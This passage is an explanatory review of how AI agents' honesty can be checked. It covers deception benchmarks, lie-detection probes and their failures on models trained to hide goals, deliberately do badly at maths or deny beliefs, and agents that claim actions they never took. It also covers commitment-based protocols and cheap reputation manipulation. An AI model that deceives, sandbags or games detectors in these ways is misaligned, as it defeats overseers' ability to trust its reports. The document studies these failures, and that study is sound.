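Researchers deal with these explanations by comparing many cases. *DecepEval* (2026) describes 1,532 test cases, each with a neutral version and one that adds an inducement to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive. Slips and misunderstandings should be about as common in both versions, so a higher rate of deception with the inducement is probably due to the inducement. Inducements raised the rate across the nine models tested. But a buyer that sees a single contradiction has no neutral version to compare it with, and can't tell from these averages whether that contradiction was a slip.

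### How well agents judge one another

Agents might find signs of lying other than contradictions in each other's messages. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) examines dialogue that language models produced in Chinese games of Werewolf, where "wolves" hide among villagers. Models acting as judges were right on 61% to 70% of 480 queries. Classifiers trained on the dialogue seemed to do well, but they were also good at separating ordinary villagers from villager-side players with special roles, although neither group contains a wolf. They may therefore have learned how each role talks, which would be little help in catching a liar in another setting.

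Suspicion can also be harmful when the speaker is honest. In the 79 original Four Bridges games where the informed agent behaved honestly, about half of the other agents questioned its warnings. Of the agents that questioned them, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. This doesn't prove that doubting caused the harm, but a gap in the same direction appeared within several models. With Grok 4.6, for example, 92% of the agents that questioned a warning entered the death room, compared with 39% of those that didn't. Still, the agents had some reason to doubt, because as far as they knew, nobody could tell the rooms apart. In Habermas's terms, the warning failed on its practical claim, that the speaker was justified in making it.

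The organisers supplied that justification by announcing that one player knew. Casey and colleagues found that at least one agent entered the death room in 88% of the original games with an honest informed agent, but in only one of 229 such games after the announcement. The players had no reason to doubt the organisers, but they learned from the announcement only that such a warning could have a basis, not whether anyone was sincere.

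Listeners can also compare what agents announce with what they do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed over a shared resource and declared which neighbour they would attack next. Some declarations were deceptive even when the agents had no permission to lie. In some versions of the game, agents could see how often each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. Groups that had both this record and information about the state of the resource depleted it less. An agent can't tell from the record whether a neighbour never meant what it declared or changed its mind, but it may not need to know this to decide how to defend itself.

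## Experiments with access to a model's internals

A buyer might learn more about what a seller's agent believes by inspecting the language model that writes the agent's messages, if the seller allowed it. But the model consists of billions of numbers, and none of them is labelled as its belief about the seller's stock. Researchers have looked for signs of lying inside such models, and have tested their methods on models that they told or trained to lie.

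### How the detectors work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in dozens of successive layers. It then uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the other party can't see it. A lie detector can use the probabilities, the activations or the written reasoning.

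In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie. The questions had nothing to do with the lie's content, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The researchers asked each question separately, resetting the conversation every time to the point just after the suspected lie. A simple classifier then estimated from the answers whether the model had lied. It usually did better with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" than with the answers, because a small shift in probability often leaves the answer unchanged.

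Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, using lies that the model told on instruction. The classifier separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly on new topics. In role-played situations where a lie was merely useful, such as selling a breed of dog prone to illness, its AUROC was 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers didn't know why the method worked. It seemed to respond to a readiness to lie, since it could also flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so.

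A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Researchers run a model on many examples of true and false statements, or of honest and dishonest answers, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then find the weights that best separate the two groups. A linear probe gives a new statement the score

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

where $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. If the score is above a chosen cut-off, the statement counts as a lie.

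A probe may detect something that merely correlates with lying or falsehood in its training examples. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports on probes trained on statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes classified simple scientific statements correctly 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

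The third option is to have another language model read the conversation, including the first model's reasoning, and judge whether the first model lied. This is easy if the reasoning explicitly includes a plan to give a false answer. The judge has little useful evidence if the first model writes no reasoning, or if that reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

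The UK AI Security Institute tested all these approaches in June 2026. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier, a judge (GPT-5.5 Pro) and two probes. One probe, which follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reads the activations while the model answers. The other, which Cooney and colleagues developed, reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question "Did you lie?"

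They report balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest statements equal weight however many there are of each:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of lies flagged} + \text{share of honest statements cleared}}{2}$$

A detector that calls everything honest clears every honest statement but flags no lies, so it scores 0.5. A perfect detector scores 1.

In the first test, 31 models with downloadable weights answered trivia questions, sometimes after being told to be honest and sometimes after being told or pressured to lie. The researchers used only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

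For the second test, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide certain behaviours, seven in all. One was to invent academic citations on AI safety, another was to do badly on purpose at maths questions in English, and a third was to assume that the user was a woman and deny it. When a user asked a model with this third behaviour to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny this, then replied that it had no such information.

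The table shows the median balanced accuracy in both tests, except that the judge's entry for the first test is a range across models:

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.52–0.99 | 0.82 |

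The judge held up best, but the second test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This removed the cases that would be hardest for a judge that reads the reasoning. In the first test, the judge scored lowest on models that don't reason in writing, such as Llama 3.3 70B at 0.53.

The other detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, instead of training it to, the first two detectors in the table still scored about 0.5, so they apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its decline.

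Some of the loss also came from the cut-off. On the trained models, the probe on the answer still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers. But its cut-off, set using ordinary text, no longer fell between them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set that probe's cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the method required each response's average score. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset.

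A buyer would need to know more than a detector's balanced accuracy. A detector that flags 31% of lies and 1% of honest statements scores 0.65, and so does one that flags 65% of lies and 35% of honest statements. If 10% of sellers' statements are lies, a statement flagged by the first detector has a 78% chance of being a lie, compared with 17% for the second.

Probes can also react to disobedience rather than dishonesty. In one test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a model is told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer is in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tested had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the correct answer as the lie. In another test, the model is told to play someone like a flat-earther, and the probe must tell true answers from false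 ones given under those same instructions. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.33, although it had scored 0.90 when the true answers came from the model's normal character. A new probe, trained partly on examples where the instructions require a wrong answer, scored 0.98, but the paper warns that other misleading patterns probably remain.

### Knowing what the model believes

All these scores depend on someone having labelled each test statement as a lie or as honest. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. As Cooney and colleagues point out, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words by reflex. In either case, a detector that finds no lie is right, but the test counts this as a miss.

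A survey of seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Confessions weren't reliable evidence either. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to a hidden objective although nobody had trained it to have one, and wrongly answered "yes" to three related questions about secret goals.

To label a statement a lie, researchers must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues call this a circularity. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method has already exposed, and those may be easier to detect than the rest.

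Cooney and colleagues tried to address this by checking whether the hidden belief affected the models' behaviour when nobody had asked about it. Of the models trained to assume a gender, one Qwen version acted on that assumption in 60% of new situations and the other in 78%. The models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. These results make a mere reflex less likely, but some of the evidence again comes from written reasoning, and the researchers had trained the models on examples of such reasoning. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs but might still be useful alongside other checks.

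A better test could eventually solve the problem if the models have definite beliefs. If they don't, some statements have no correct label, which is the difficulty Singh raised for agents built in different ways. Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that language models have beliefs, partly because training rewards the models only for predicting the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann consider this reasoning mistaken, because tracking the truth can help a system do something else well. They think it is largely an empirical question whether language models track the truth. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what the models do.

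Ren and colleagues have some evidence that models have beliefs. They cite a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board, and they found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to their neutral questions. However, representing something isn't the same as believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent the world but points out that even minds with beliefs have other kinds of representation. A person can picture ten boxes on a shelf while imagining, hoping or planning, without believing that they are there.

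Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. Roughly, it should be accurate where we would expect the model to know the answer, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The probes that failed on negated sentences had not found anything that meets the second condition. The last condition would rule out a "raining" entry that the rest of the program never uses. These conditions make the question more precise, but a representation might meet them for one subject and not for another, or only while the model plays a certain role. The buyer might then get no clear answer about the one belief it cares about.

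### Training probes on a much larger set of lies

Four months after the Institute's study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with probes. The researchers avoided the circularity in training by using statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model then says it passed, anyone can label the statement false without studying the model. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations, half with a falsehood and half without. They also used larger probes. The main one reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, whereas the "Did you lie?" probe reads one layer at the final "yes" or "no".

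They then tested whether these probes could detect lies that aren't evident from the conversation. In one test, they took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added a hint pointing to a different answer. They used the probes to predict whether the model's new answer matched its original one. On most of the larger models, the main probe had an AUROC close to 1.

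In another test, models from Chinese developers answered politically sensitive questions. All four types of probe in the study scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But another language model had labelled the answers by whether they were false rather than by whether the model that gave them believed them. The researchers also left out the 81% to 92% of answers that fell between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive.

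The hidden-goal test included seven of the Institute's models and an eighth, which steers some customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. Each model denied having various hidden goals, including the one it really had. The researchers removed its reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and let the probe read the activations. They compared this with a simpler measure, the probabilities that the model itself gave to "yes" and "no" in reply. For each measure, they set the cut-off so that it flagged at most 2% of honest denials:

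| What the model hides | AUROC of probe | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught from the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters certain researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
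| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Does badly at maths on purpose | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The median model had an AUROC of about 0.91, but the probe caught only about 40% of its lies. The model's own probabilities did almost as well, at 39%, so on this test the larger probes offered little advantage over a measure that doesn't use activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a closer comparison with the "Did you lie?" probe on the Institute's seven models, this time leaving the models' reasoning in the conversation. Their main probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 in the Institute's study. The two studies also differed in their questions and some of their models, so the training data and the new design may not explain the whole gap.

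These results only partly resolve the circularity. Training on visible contradictions avoids it, but the hidden-goal test brings it back, because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a denial as a lie only if a monitor had found the lie in the model's reasoning. The probe didn't have that reasoning, so it detected something that the conversation alone wouldn't reveal. But nobody knows how well it would work on a model that never writes down what it is hiding. The exam questions replace the reasoning monitor with neutral questions, which work only for beliefs that a model will reveal when it has no reason to lie.

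The maths model shows how hard it is to interpret a miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe works and that the model doesn't really believe it has a hidden goal when someone simply asks. To test this, they let the model answer a maths question badly before asking about its goal, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the AUROC may also have risen because the denial now contradicted the bad answer in the conversation, which is the kind of falsehood they had trained the probe to find. If researchers can always explain a miss as a missing belief, they need independent evidence of the belief before they can say how often the probe fails.

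Even an excellent detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately excluded such statements. If a seller's agent truthfully reports ten units but doesn't mention their water damage, there is no false statement for these probes to detect.

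### What strangers would have to share

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed their method for someone who can't look inside the other party's model. A buyer could try it on a seller's agent, but would need to return to the same point in the conversation dozens of times, and the seller's software could refuse to answer odd questions. The method did no better than guessing on the models the Institute had trained to hide something. To use a probe, the buyer needs the model's weights, including any changes the seller has made through further training. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the eight models with hidden goals, although all eight were versions of the same Qwen model.

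The buyer would also need the seller's private instructions. The Bird Labs model receives a line stating whether the customer has an enterprise or a free account. With "enterprise", it recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 questions about computer chips, and with "free" it never did. It denies having a hidden goal to both kinds of customer, but the denial is a lie only to enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. A buyer that tested the same weights with the "free" line would correctly conclude that the model was honest under those instructions, but would learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

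Sellers have good reasons to keep their instructions private, since these may include the lowest price they will accept. An inspector that both sides trust could run the probe and report only the result. The inspector would also have to see the agent's sources of information. Otherwise the seller could give an honest model a false stock record, as in the two-record agent, and even a perfect probe would find no lie.

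Finally, as with a published program, the buyer would need proof that the inspected model is the one replying. The buyer could run the weights and instructions itself, with randomness turned off, and check that they produce the message it received. But a reply as short as "ten" would match the output of many different models. For stronger proof, someone the buyer trusts would have to control the computer that runs the seller's agent, or check what that computer is running during the conversation.

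## Systems in use: public commitments in place of sincerity

Few sellers would let a stranger control the computer that runs their agent to prove that a message was sincere. In the same paper as the claim about sincerity, Singh proposed avoiding the need for such proof by defining a message by what its sender publicly owes others after sending it. The buyer can then check whether the seller kept its commitments without knowing what the seller believed.

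### What a message commits its sender to

A social commitment is an obligation that one agent, the debtor, owes another, the creditor. Singh writes $C(x, y, p)$ for a commitment by agent *x* to agent *y* that *p* is true. Informing someone of *p* creates three commitments, and so does promising *p*:

| Commitment about | inform(x, y, p) | promise(x, y, p) |
|---|---|---|
| The world | $C(x, y, p)$ | $C(x, y, RFp)$ |
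| The speaker's mind | $C(x, y, xBp)$ | $C(x, y, xIFp)$ |
| The speaker's entitlement | $C(x, G, \mathit{inform}(x,y,p) \rightsquigarrow p)$ | $C(x, G, \mathit{promise}(x,y,p) \rightsquigarrow RFp)$ |

Here $xB$ means "x believes", $xI$ means "x intends", and $Fp$ means that *p* will eventually be true. Events could take several courses after a promise, and $R$ denotes the one they actually take. The three rows correspond to Habermas's objective, subjective and practical claims.

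The speaker owes the commitments about entitlement to the whole group, *G*, such as the market where the agents trade. The arrow means, roughly, that *p* holds whenever *x* sends this message in similar situations. A seller that guesses "ten" and happens to be right therefore keeps its commitment about the world but not the one about its entitlement.

Singh wants designers to build and check protocols using the commitments about the world and about entitlement. The seller still owes the buyer sincerity, but the buyer can't reliably check it, so Singh concludes that this part of the meaning "cannot be used in open environments". Institutions already rely on public acts in this way. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid whether or not they meant to, and a customer who presses "submit" has authorised a charge.

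In this notation, when a seller *informs* the buyer that it intends to ship, its commitment about the world is $C(x, y, xIFp)$. When the seller promises to ship, the same formula is its commitment about the speaker's mind, which is the part Singh considers unusable. A buyer that wants something it can check should therefore ask the seller to promise the shipment.

### Following one promise to Friday

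Singh's formula for a promise has no deadline. It requires only that the goods ship eventually, so a seller that hasn't shipped after a year can still say that it will. An observer can never record a breach of such a promise. Most sales also depend on payment. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers compare their views on how to define messages, and they describe a commitment as having a condition as well as a result. With a condition and two deadlines, the seller's promise becomes:

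$$C\big(\text{seller},\ \text{buyer},\ \text{buyer pays by noon Thursday},\ \text{carrier has the goods by 6 p.m. Friday}\big)$$

Suppose the seller makes this promise on Wednesday. The table shows what can happen next and what an observer with access to the messages, the payment system and the carrier's log can record:

| Event | Evidence | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The seller sends the promise | The message | Waiting for payment |
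| The buyer pays on Thursday morning | Payment record | The seller now has to ship |
| The buyer hasn't paid by noon on Thursday | No payment on record | Expired |
| The carrier collects the goods on Friday | Entry in the carrier's log | Fulfilled |
| 6 p.m. on Friday passes without a collection | No entry in the carrier's log | Broken |
| The buyer tells the seller not to bother | The buyer's message | Released |
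| The seller says it won't ship after all | The seller's message | Cancelled, and the seller owes what the market's rules prescribe |

The observer can judge whether a seller kept its commitment without knowing what the seller intended. A seller that planned to keep the money but shipped because no better offer turned up has fulfilled its commitment, while one that intended to ship but couldn't because of a strike has broken it.

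How useful the evidence is depends on the event that the parties chose. If the seller ships a parcel full of bricks and the carrier logs it, the seller has still done what the commitment literally required. If the parties write "the buyer receives ten working units" instead, the commitment is closer to what the buyer wants, but someone has to open the parcel and test the units.

A seller that cancels still has obligations. Singh notes that when an agent breaks a commitment, a further commitment, or metacommitment, usually governs what happens next and may prescribe a substitute. The market might require any seller that cancels after payment to refund the buyer by Monday. The refund has its own debtor, creditor and deadline, so the observer can track it just like the shipment. If the seller doesn't pay the refund either, someone has to be able to enforce it, for instance by drawing on a deposit.

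Only the buyer can release the seller, because the seller owes the shipment to the buyer. Language models don't reliably follow this rule. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a scripted workplace chat. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them, while larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them directly that they were released. Nearly all the models resumed a promise when a bystander told them to. A safer design would have ordinary code check who sent a release before the model acts on it.

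The seller's promise may depend on the carrier's. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that track such chains of commitments. When an agent further down the chain breaks its commitment, the agent that delegated the work closes that commitment and may make a new one with another agent. If the carrier doesn't turn up, the seller can book another and still meet its deadline. If the seller ships late, an observer who can see both commitments has evidence of an innocent explanation.

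Tracking commitments doesn't help the buyer detect bad faith in advance. Until 6 p.m. on Friday, a seller that never meant to ship can have the same record as one that did, and by then the buyer has paid. A buyer that could check intentions would have known on Wednesday. Without that ability, the buyer can get some warning by asking for a commitment with an earlier deadline, such as booking the carrier by Thursday morning, and paying only after confirming the booking. But a dishonest seller can book a carrier and cancel later, so this mainly helps against sellers that wouldn't bother to make a fake booking.

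### Objections to leaving out belief

The nine researchers agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems has to rest on social rather than mental concepts, and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for these systems. They disagreed about how much commitments can explain.

Frank Dignum objected that replacing beliefs with commitments only moves the problem, because nobody has defined how an agent's commitments affect its behaviour. Everyone can work out which commitments a message creates, but not what the agent will do. Amit Chopra replied that a commitment expresses an expectation, and an agent that fails to meet it has not complied. The agent decides whether to comply, and any institution that wants to punish breaches first needs a definition of a breach. The reply is convincing as a defence of the semantics, but the buyer still has to decide whether to pay. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco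 Colombetti suggested that institutions could encourage compliance through sanctions or by spreading information about an agent's reputation.

Rovatsos, Nickles and Weiss (2003), in *Interaction is Meaning*, had taken the same point further. They argued that mental states and commitments don't help an agent predict what others will do unless they are linked to how those others work. They proposed defining a message by what has usually followed it. If agents have shipped after 19 of 20 promises, "I promise to ship" means a 95% chance of a shipment. This gives the buyer the prediction it wants, but the proposal assumes that a message means the same thing whichever agent sends it. A newcomer that plans to take the money and disappear would therefore start with the good record of everyone before it. The definition also doesn't identify a breach, because if sellers generally stopped shipping,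 "I promise to ship" would come to mean that they probably won't.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that *assertions* create obligations at all. When someone says that the meat ought to be ready because it has been in the oven for 90 minutes, "ought" expresses an expectation and doesn't impose an obligation. In their view, a statement "ought" to be true in a similar sense, because people rely on statements as indicators of how things are. Singh replied that they were considering only commitments to act, while an agent can also be committed to a claim it has made. In Singh's view, the seller whose clerk forgot to record a sale broke a commitment by reporting ten units when there were nine, even though the seller was sincere. According to Jones and Artikis, the report was unreliable, but the seller owes the buyer nothing unless a further rule creates an obligation.

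Jamal Bentahar argued that beliefs and intentions are still important because agents need them to decide what to say. Singh agreed that agents reason about what to say but wanted to keep that reasoning out of the language. For example, two sellers can use the same definition of "promise" while following different private strategies. Singh blamed the problems of KQML and FIPA on mixing up such definitions with agents' strategies.

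### When the parties have different records

An observer can only record what it sees, so two accurate logs can disagree about whether a promise still holds. Suppose the seller may withdraw its promise to ship until the buyer pays, and it sends a withdrawal just as the buyer sends the payment. By the buyer's log, the seller has to ship because the buyer paid before the withdrawal arrived, but by the seller's log, the seller owes nothing because it withdrew before the payment arrived. Chopra warned about such conflicts in 2011, since agents in a real system see different messages and no central record exists.

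One response is to design protocols that each agent can follow correctly using only its own log. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes software for this. An agent may send a message as soon as its own log contains the information the message depends on. After a buyer's request, for example, the buyer can pay and the seller can ship in either order, and it doesn't matter if messages arrive late or twice. Before anyone builds an agent, a program checks whether two agents could ever give the same piece of information different values. In a faulty version of the purchase protocol, both the buyer's payment message and the seller's shipment message set the value of "paid", and the program reports the conflict. A designer could likewise avoid the dispute over the withdrawal by letting only the seller decide whether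 the offer is still open, so that the buyer pays after the seller confirms it.

Some uncertainty remains, because a seller that has received no payment can't tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network delayed it. Chopra, Christie and Singh give the seller a rule for sending up to five daily reminders. The seller's log can show only that no payment arrived by noon on Thursday, so the parties need to agree in advance whether the deadline is for sending the payment or for its arrival.

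### Binding whatever the speaker believes

Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, take a middle position. They keep the language of belief but apply it to what agents have publicly expressed. They write $G_K A$ when *A* is "grounded" for a group *K*, meaning that the group has publicly established it. For a single agent, $G_i A$ simply means that *i* believes *A*. After agent *i* informs others of *A* in front of *K*, the following holds:

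$$G_K\, G_i\, A$$

It is now public for the group that *i* believes *A*, whether or not *i* does. The speaker lies when $G_K G_i A$ is true and $G_i A$ is false, which the logic allows. Members of the group may privately think that the speaker lied, but they "cannot deny that he has incurred a commitment". A buyer that doubts the seller's report of ten units can therefore still hold the seller to it.

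Contradictions are easier to deal with on this view. An agent may inform a group of *A* only if it hasn't already expressed to that group that it doesn't believe *A*. A seller that has reported having ten units has publicly expressed a belief that rules out having none, so it breaks the rule if it then reports none to the same buyer. The buyer can conclude this without assuming that the seller's beliefs were consistent or stayed the same, because the rule concerns only what the seller expressed. The buyer must still know that the same agent sent both messages and that they conflict.

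The rule is too strict for an honest seller that has just discovered a mistake. Gaudou and colleagues left changes of belief to later work, so a practical version would need a way to retract a statement. The rule also applies to only one audience at a time. In their example, an agent tells a second agent in private that a third isn't smart, then tells both of them that the third is smart. The two statements are consistent in the logic because each holds only for the group that heard it. A seller could likewise tell one buyer "ten" in private and then tell a larger group that includes this buyer "none" without breaking the rule.

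### Promises that an agent has no means of keeping

Observers can sometimes tell at once that a speaker can't keep a promise, even though they can't tell from the promise whether the speaker means it. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may be unable to run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. The agent may be unable to perform the action at all, may not be running when the time comes, or may have promised something on behalf of a person it can't instruct.

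The researchers sent language models 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and summaries the next morning. One model extracted the promises from each reply without knowing which tools the agent had. Fixed rules then compared nearly all of these promises with the agent's configuration. The researchers also counted how often the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, and how often it promised something feasible without making the required tool call.

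When the agents had no tools and no information about whether they would run again, four small models with downloadable weights failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty commitments in 37.2% and claiming an action that never happened in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked. But GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own, and ran with different settings, so the comparison is only approximate.

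The 45.9% may be somewhat high. Human annotators judged some of the replies flagged by the checker to be honest refusals or requests for more details. Tang and colleagues estimate that the rate would still be at least 31.5% after removing all such cases. The rate also depends on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates, and the small models failed on 51.7% of these, compared with 26.2% of the requests from a collection of voice commands.

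With a scheduling tool, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Tang and colleagues also tried three remedies, and the table shows how each changed the small models' results, in percentage points. The last column covers refusals of requests the agent could have carried out.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model whether it will run again and what it can do later | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
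| Instruct it to use its tools or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking the agents' replies worked best, but it made the replies more honest without making the agents do more. A model that had promised a reminder without scheduling it usually withdrew the promise, because it couldn't call the scheduler while rewriting its reply.

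In Habermas's terms, the check tests the practical claim that a speaker can do what it promises, not whether it intends to do it. A chatbot that wrongly believes it has a reminder function may promise a reminder in good faith and fail the test. A seller's agent that plans to keep the money can still pass by booking a carrier, because the checker looks only for a call to the right kind of tool. It doesn't compare the details of the call with the promise, so a booking for the wrong day would also pass.

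The checker also needs the agent's configuration, which a buyer doesn't normally have. The seller could run the checker on its own agent to avoid promising things by mistake. The seller could also show an inspector the agent's list of tools, which would reveal much less than the model's weights or private instructions. But the inspector would again need proof that the list belongs to the agent that is answering.

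### What current protocols authenticate

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, lets agents from different organisations find one another and delegate work. It is designed for agents that can't inspect one another's internal workings. Under the heading "Opaque Execution", the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent instead gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task, and the states that the task passes through.

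The card states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Its owner can sign it, and the recipient then checks the signature with the owner's public key, as the foundation's guide explains. According to AG2's developer documentation page *card signing*, this protects against someone who alters or replaces the card, for example to redirect requests or advertise abilities the agent doesn't have. But the agent's real owner can still advertise such abilities on a card with a valid signature. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls the skills on a card "largely a descriptive concept", meaning things the agent is likely to succeed at.

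In an early version of the A2A specification, Google required servers to authenticate every incoming request using the credentials sent with it. This lets a seller's agent confirm which customer's account it is dealing with, but not whether the customer means to pay.

The buyer can use these protections to establish which agent it is dealing with and what that agent has declared about itself. If the agent reports ten units and there are none, the buyer knows whom to hold responsible. The two-record agent can also have a signed card and valid credentials, because neither depends on which stock record the agent consults. Task states have a similar limit because the agent doing the work reports them, so "completed" may be false. Some of the small models that Tang and colleagues tested told users they had set reminders when they hadn't.

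### Adding commitments to the protocols

In 2026, several researchers tried to add the missing record of who owes what. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) combines A2A with the signed records of the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Its example is an airline that has to book stranded passengers into three hotels. If a hotel revises its offer after the airline's compliance check and the airline accepts the revised offer, each step may have succeeded, yet nobody has checked the accepted terms. In this design, an acceptance therefore contains a fingerprint of the exact offer it answers, so neither side can later claim that it referred to other terms.

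A signature in this system links a record to an account's key. It doesn't show that whoever controls the account has authority to commit the company, so the parties need separate evidence of that. For payments, the Agent Payments Protocol provides this evidence through signed mandates, in which a customer authorises an agent to spend money.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to detect contradictory promises. The hotels are competitors and mustn't see each other's terms, so each sees only its own exchange with the airline. Only the airline can compare all three deals. If the airline promised the same passengers to two hotels, neither hotel could discover this from the records it is allowed to see. Eberhardt and Habiba ran their system only in a test environment. A restarted agent could answer from the stored records, but they didn't measure whether shared records work better than ordinary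 messages with equally good logs.

Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, proposes that each person keep a permanent ledger of commitments that outlasts any particular agent. Routine information needs only the sender's signature. A change in a commitment, such as marking it fulfilled or moving a deadline, counts as settled only when both parties have signed it, and disagreements go to the two people. Under this rule, the seller alone couldn't declare the Friday shipment fulfilled, but a dishonest buyer could refuse to sign after receiving the goods. Liu uses a working version to coordinate the agents of a single owner, so this use doesn't test how the rules work between owners with conflicting interests.

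### Reputation records in practice

Reputation records are already in use on a large scale. ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain and lets others post ratings of it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They looked for signs of Sybil behaviour, in which one party operates many accounts that appear to be independent reviewers:

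| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

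Manipulation is cheap partly because the protocol accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single new rating can move the average to any target $\tau$:

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

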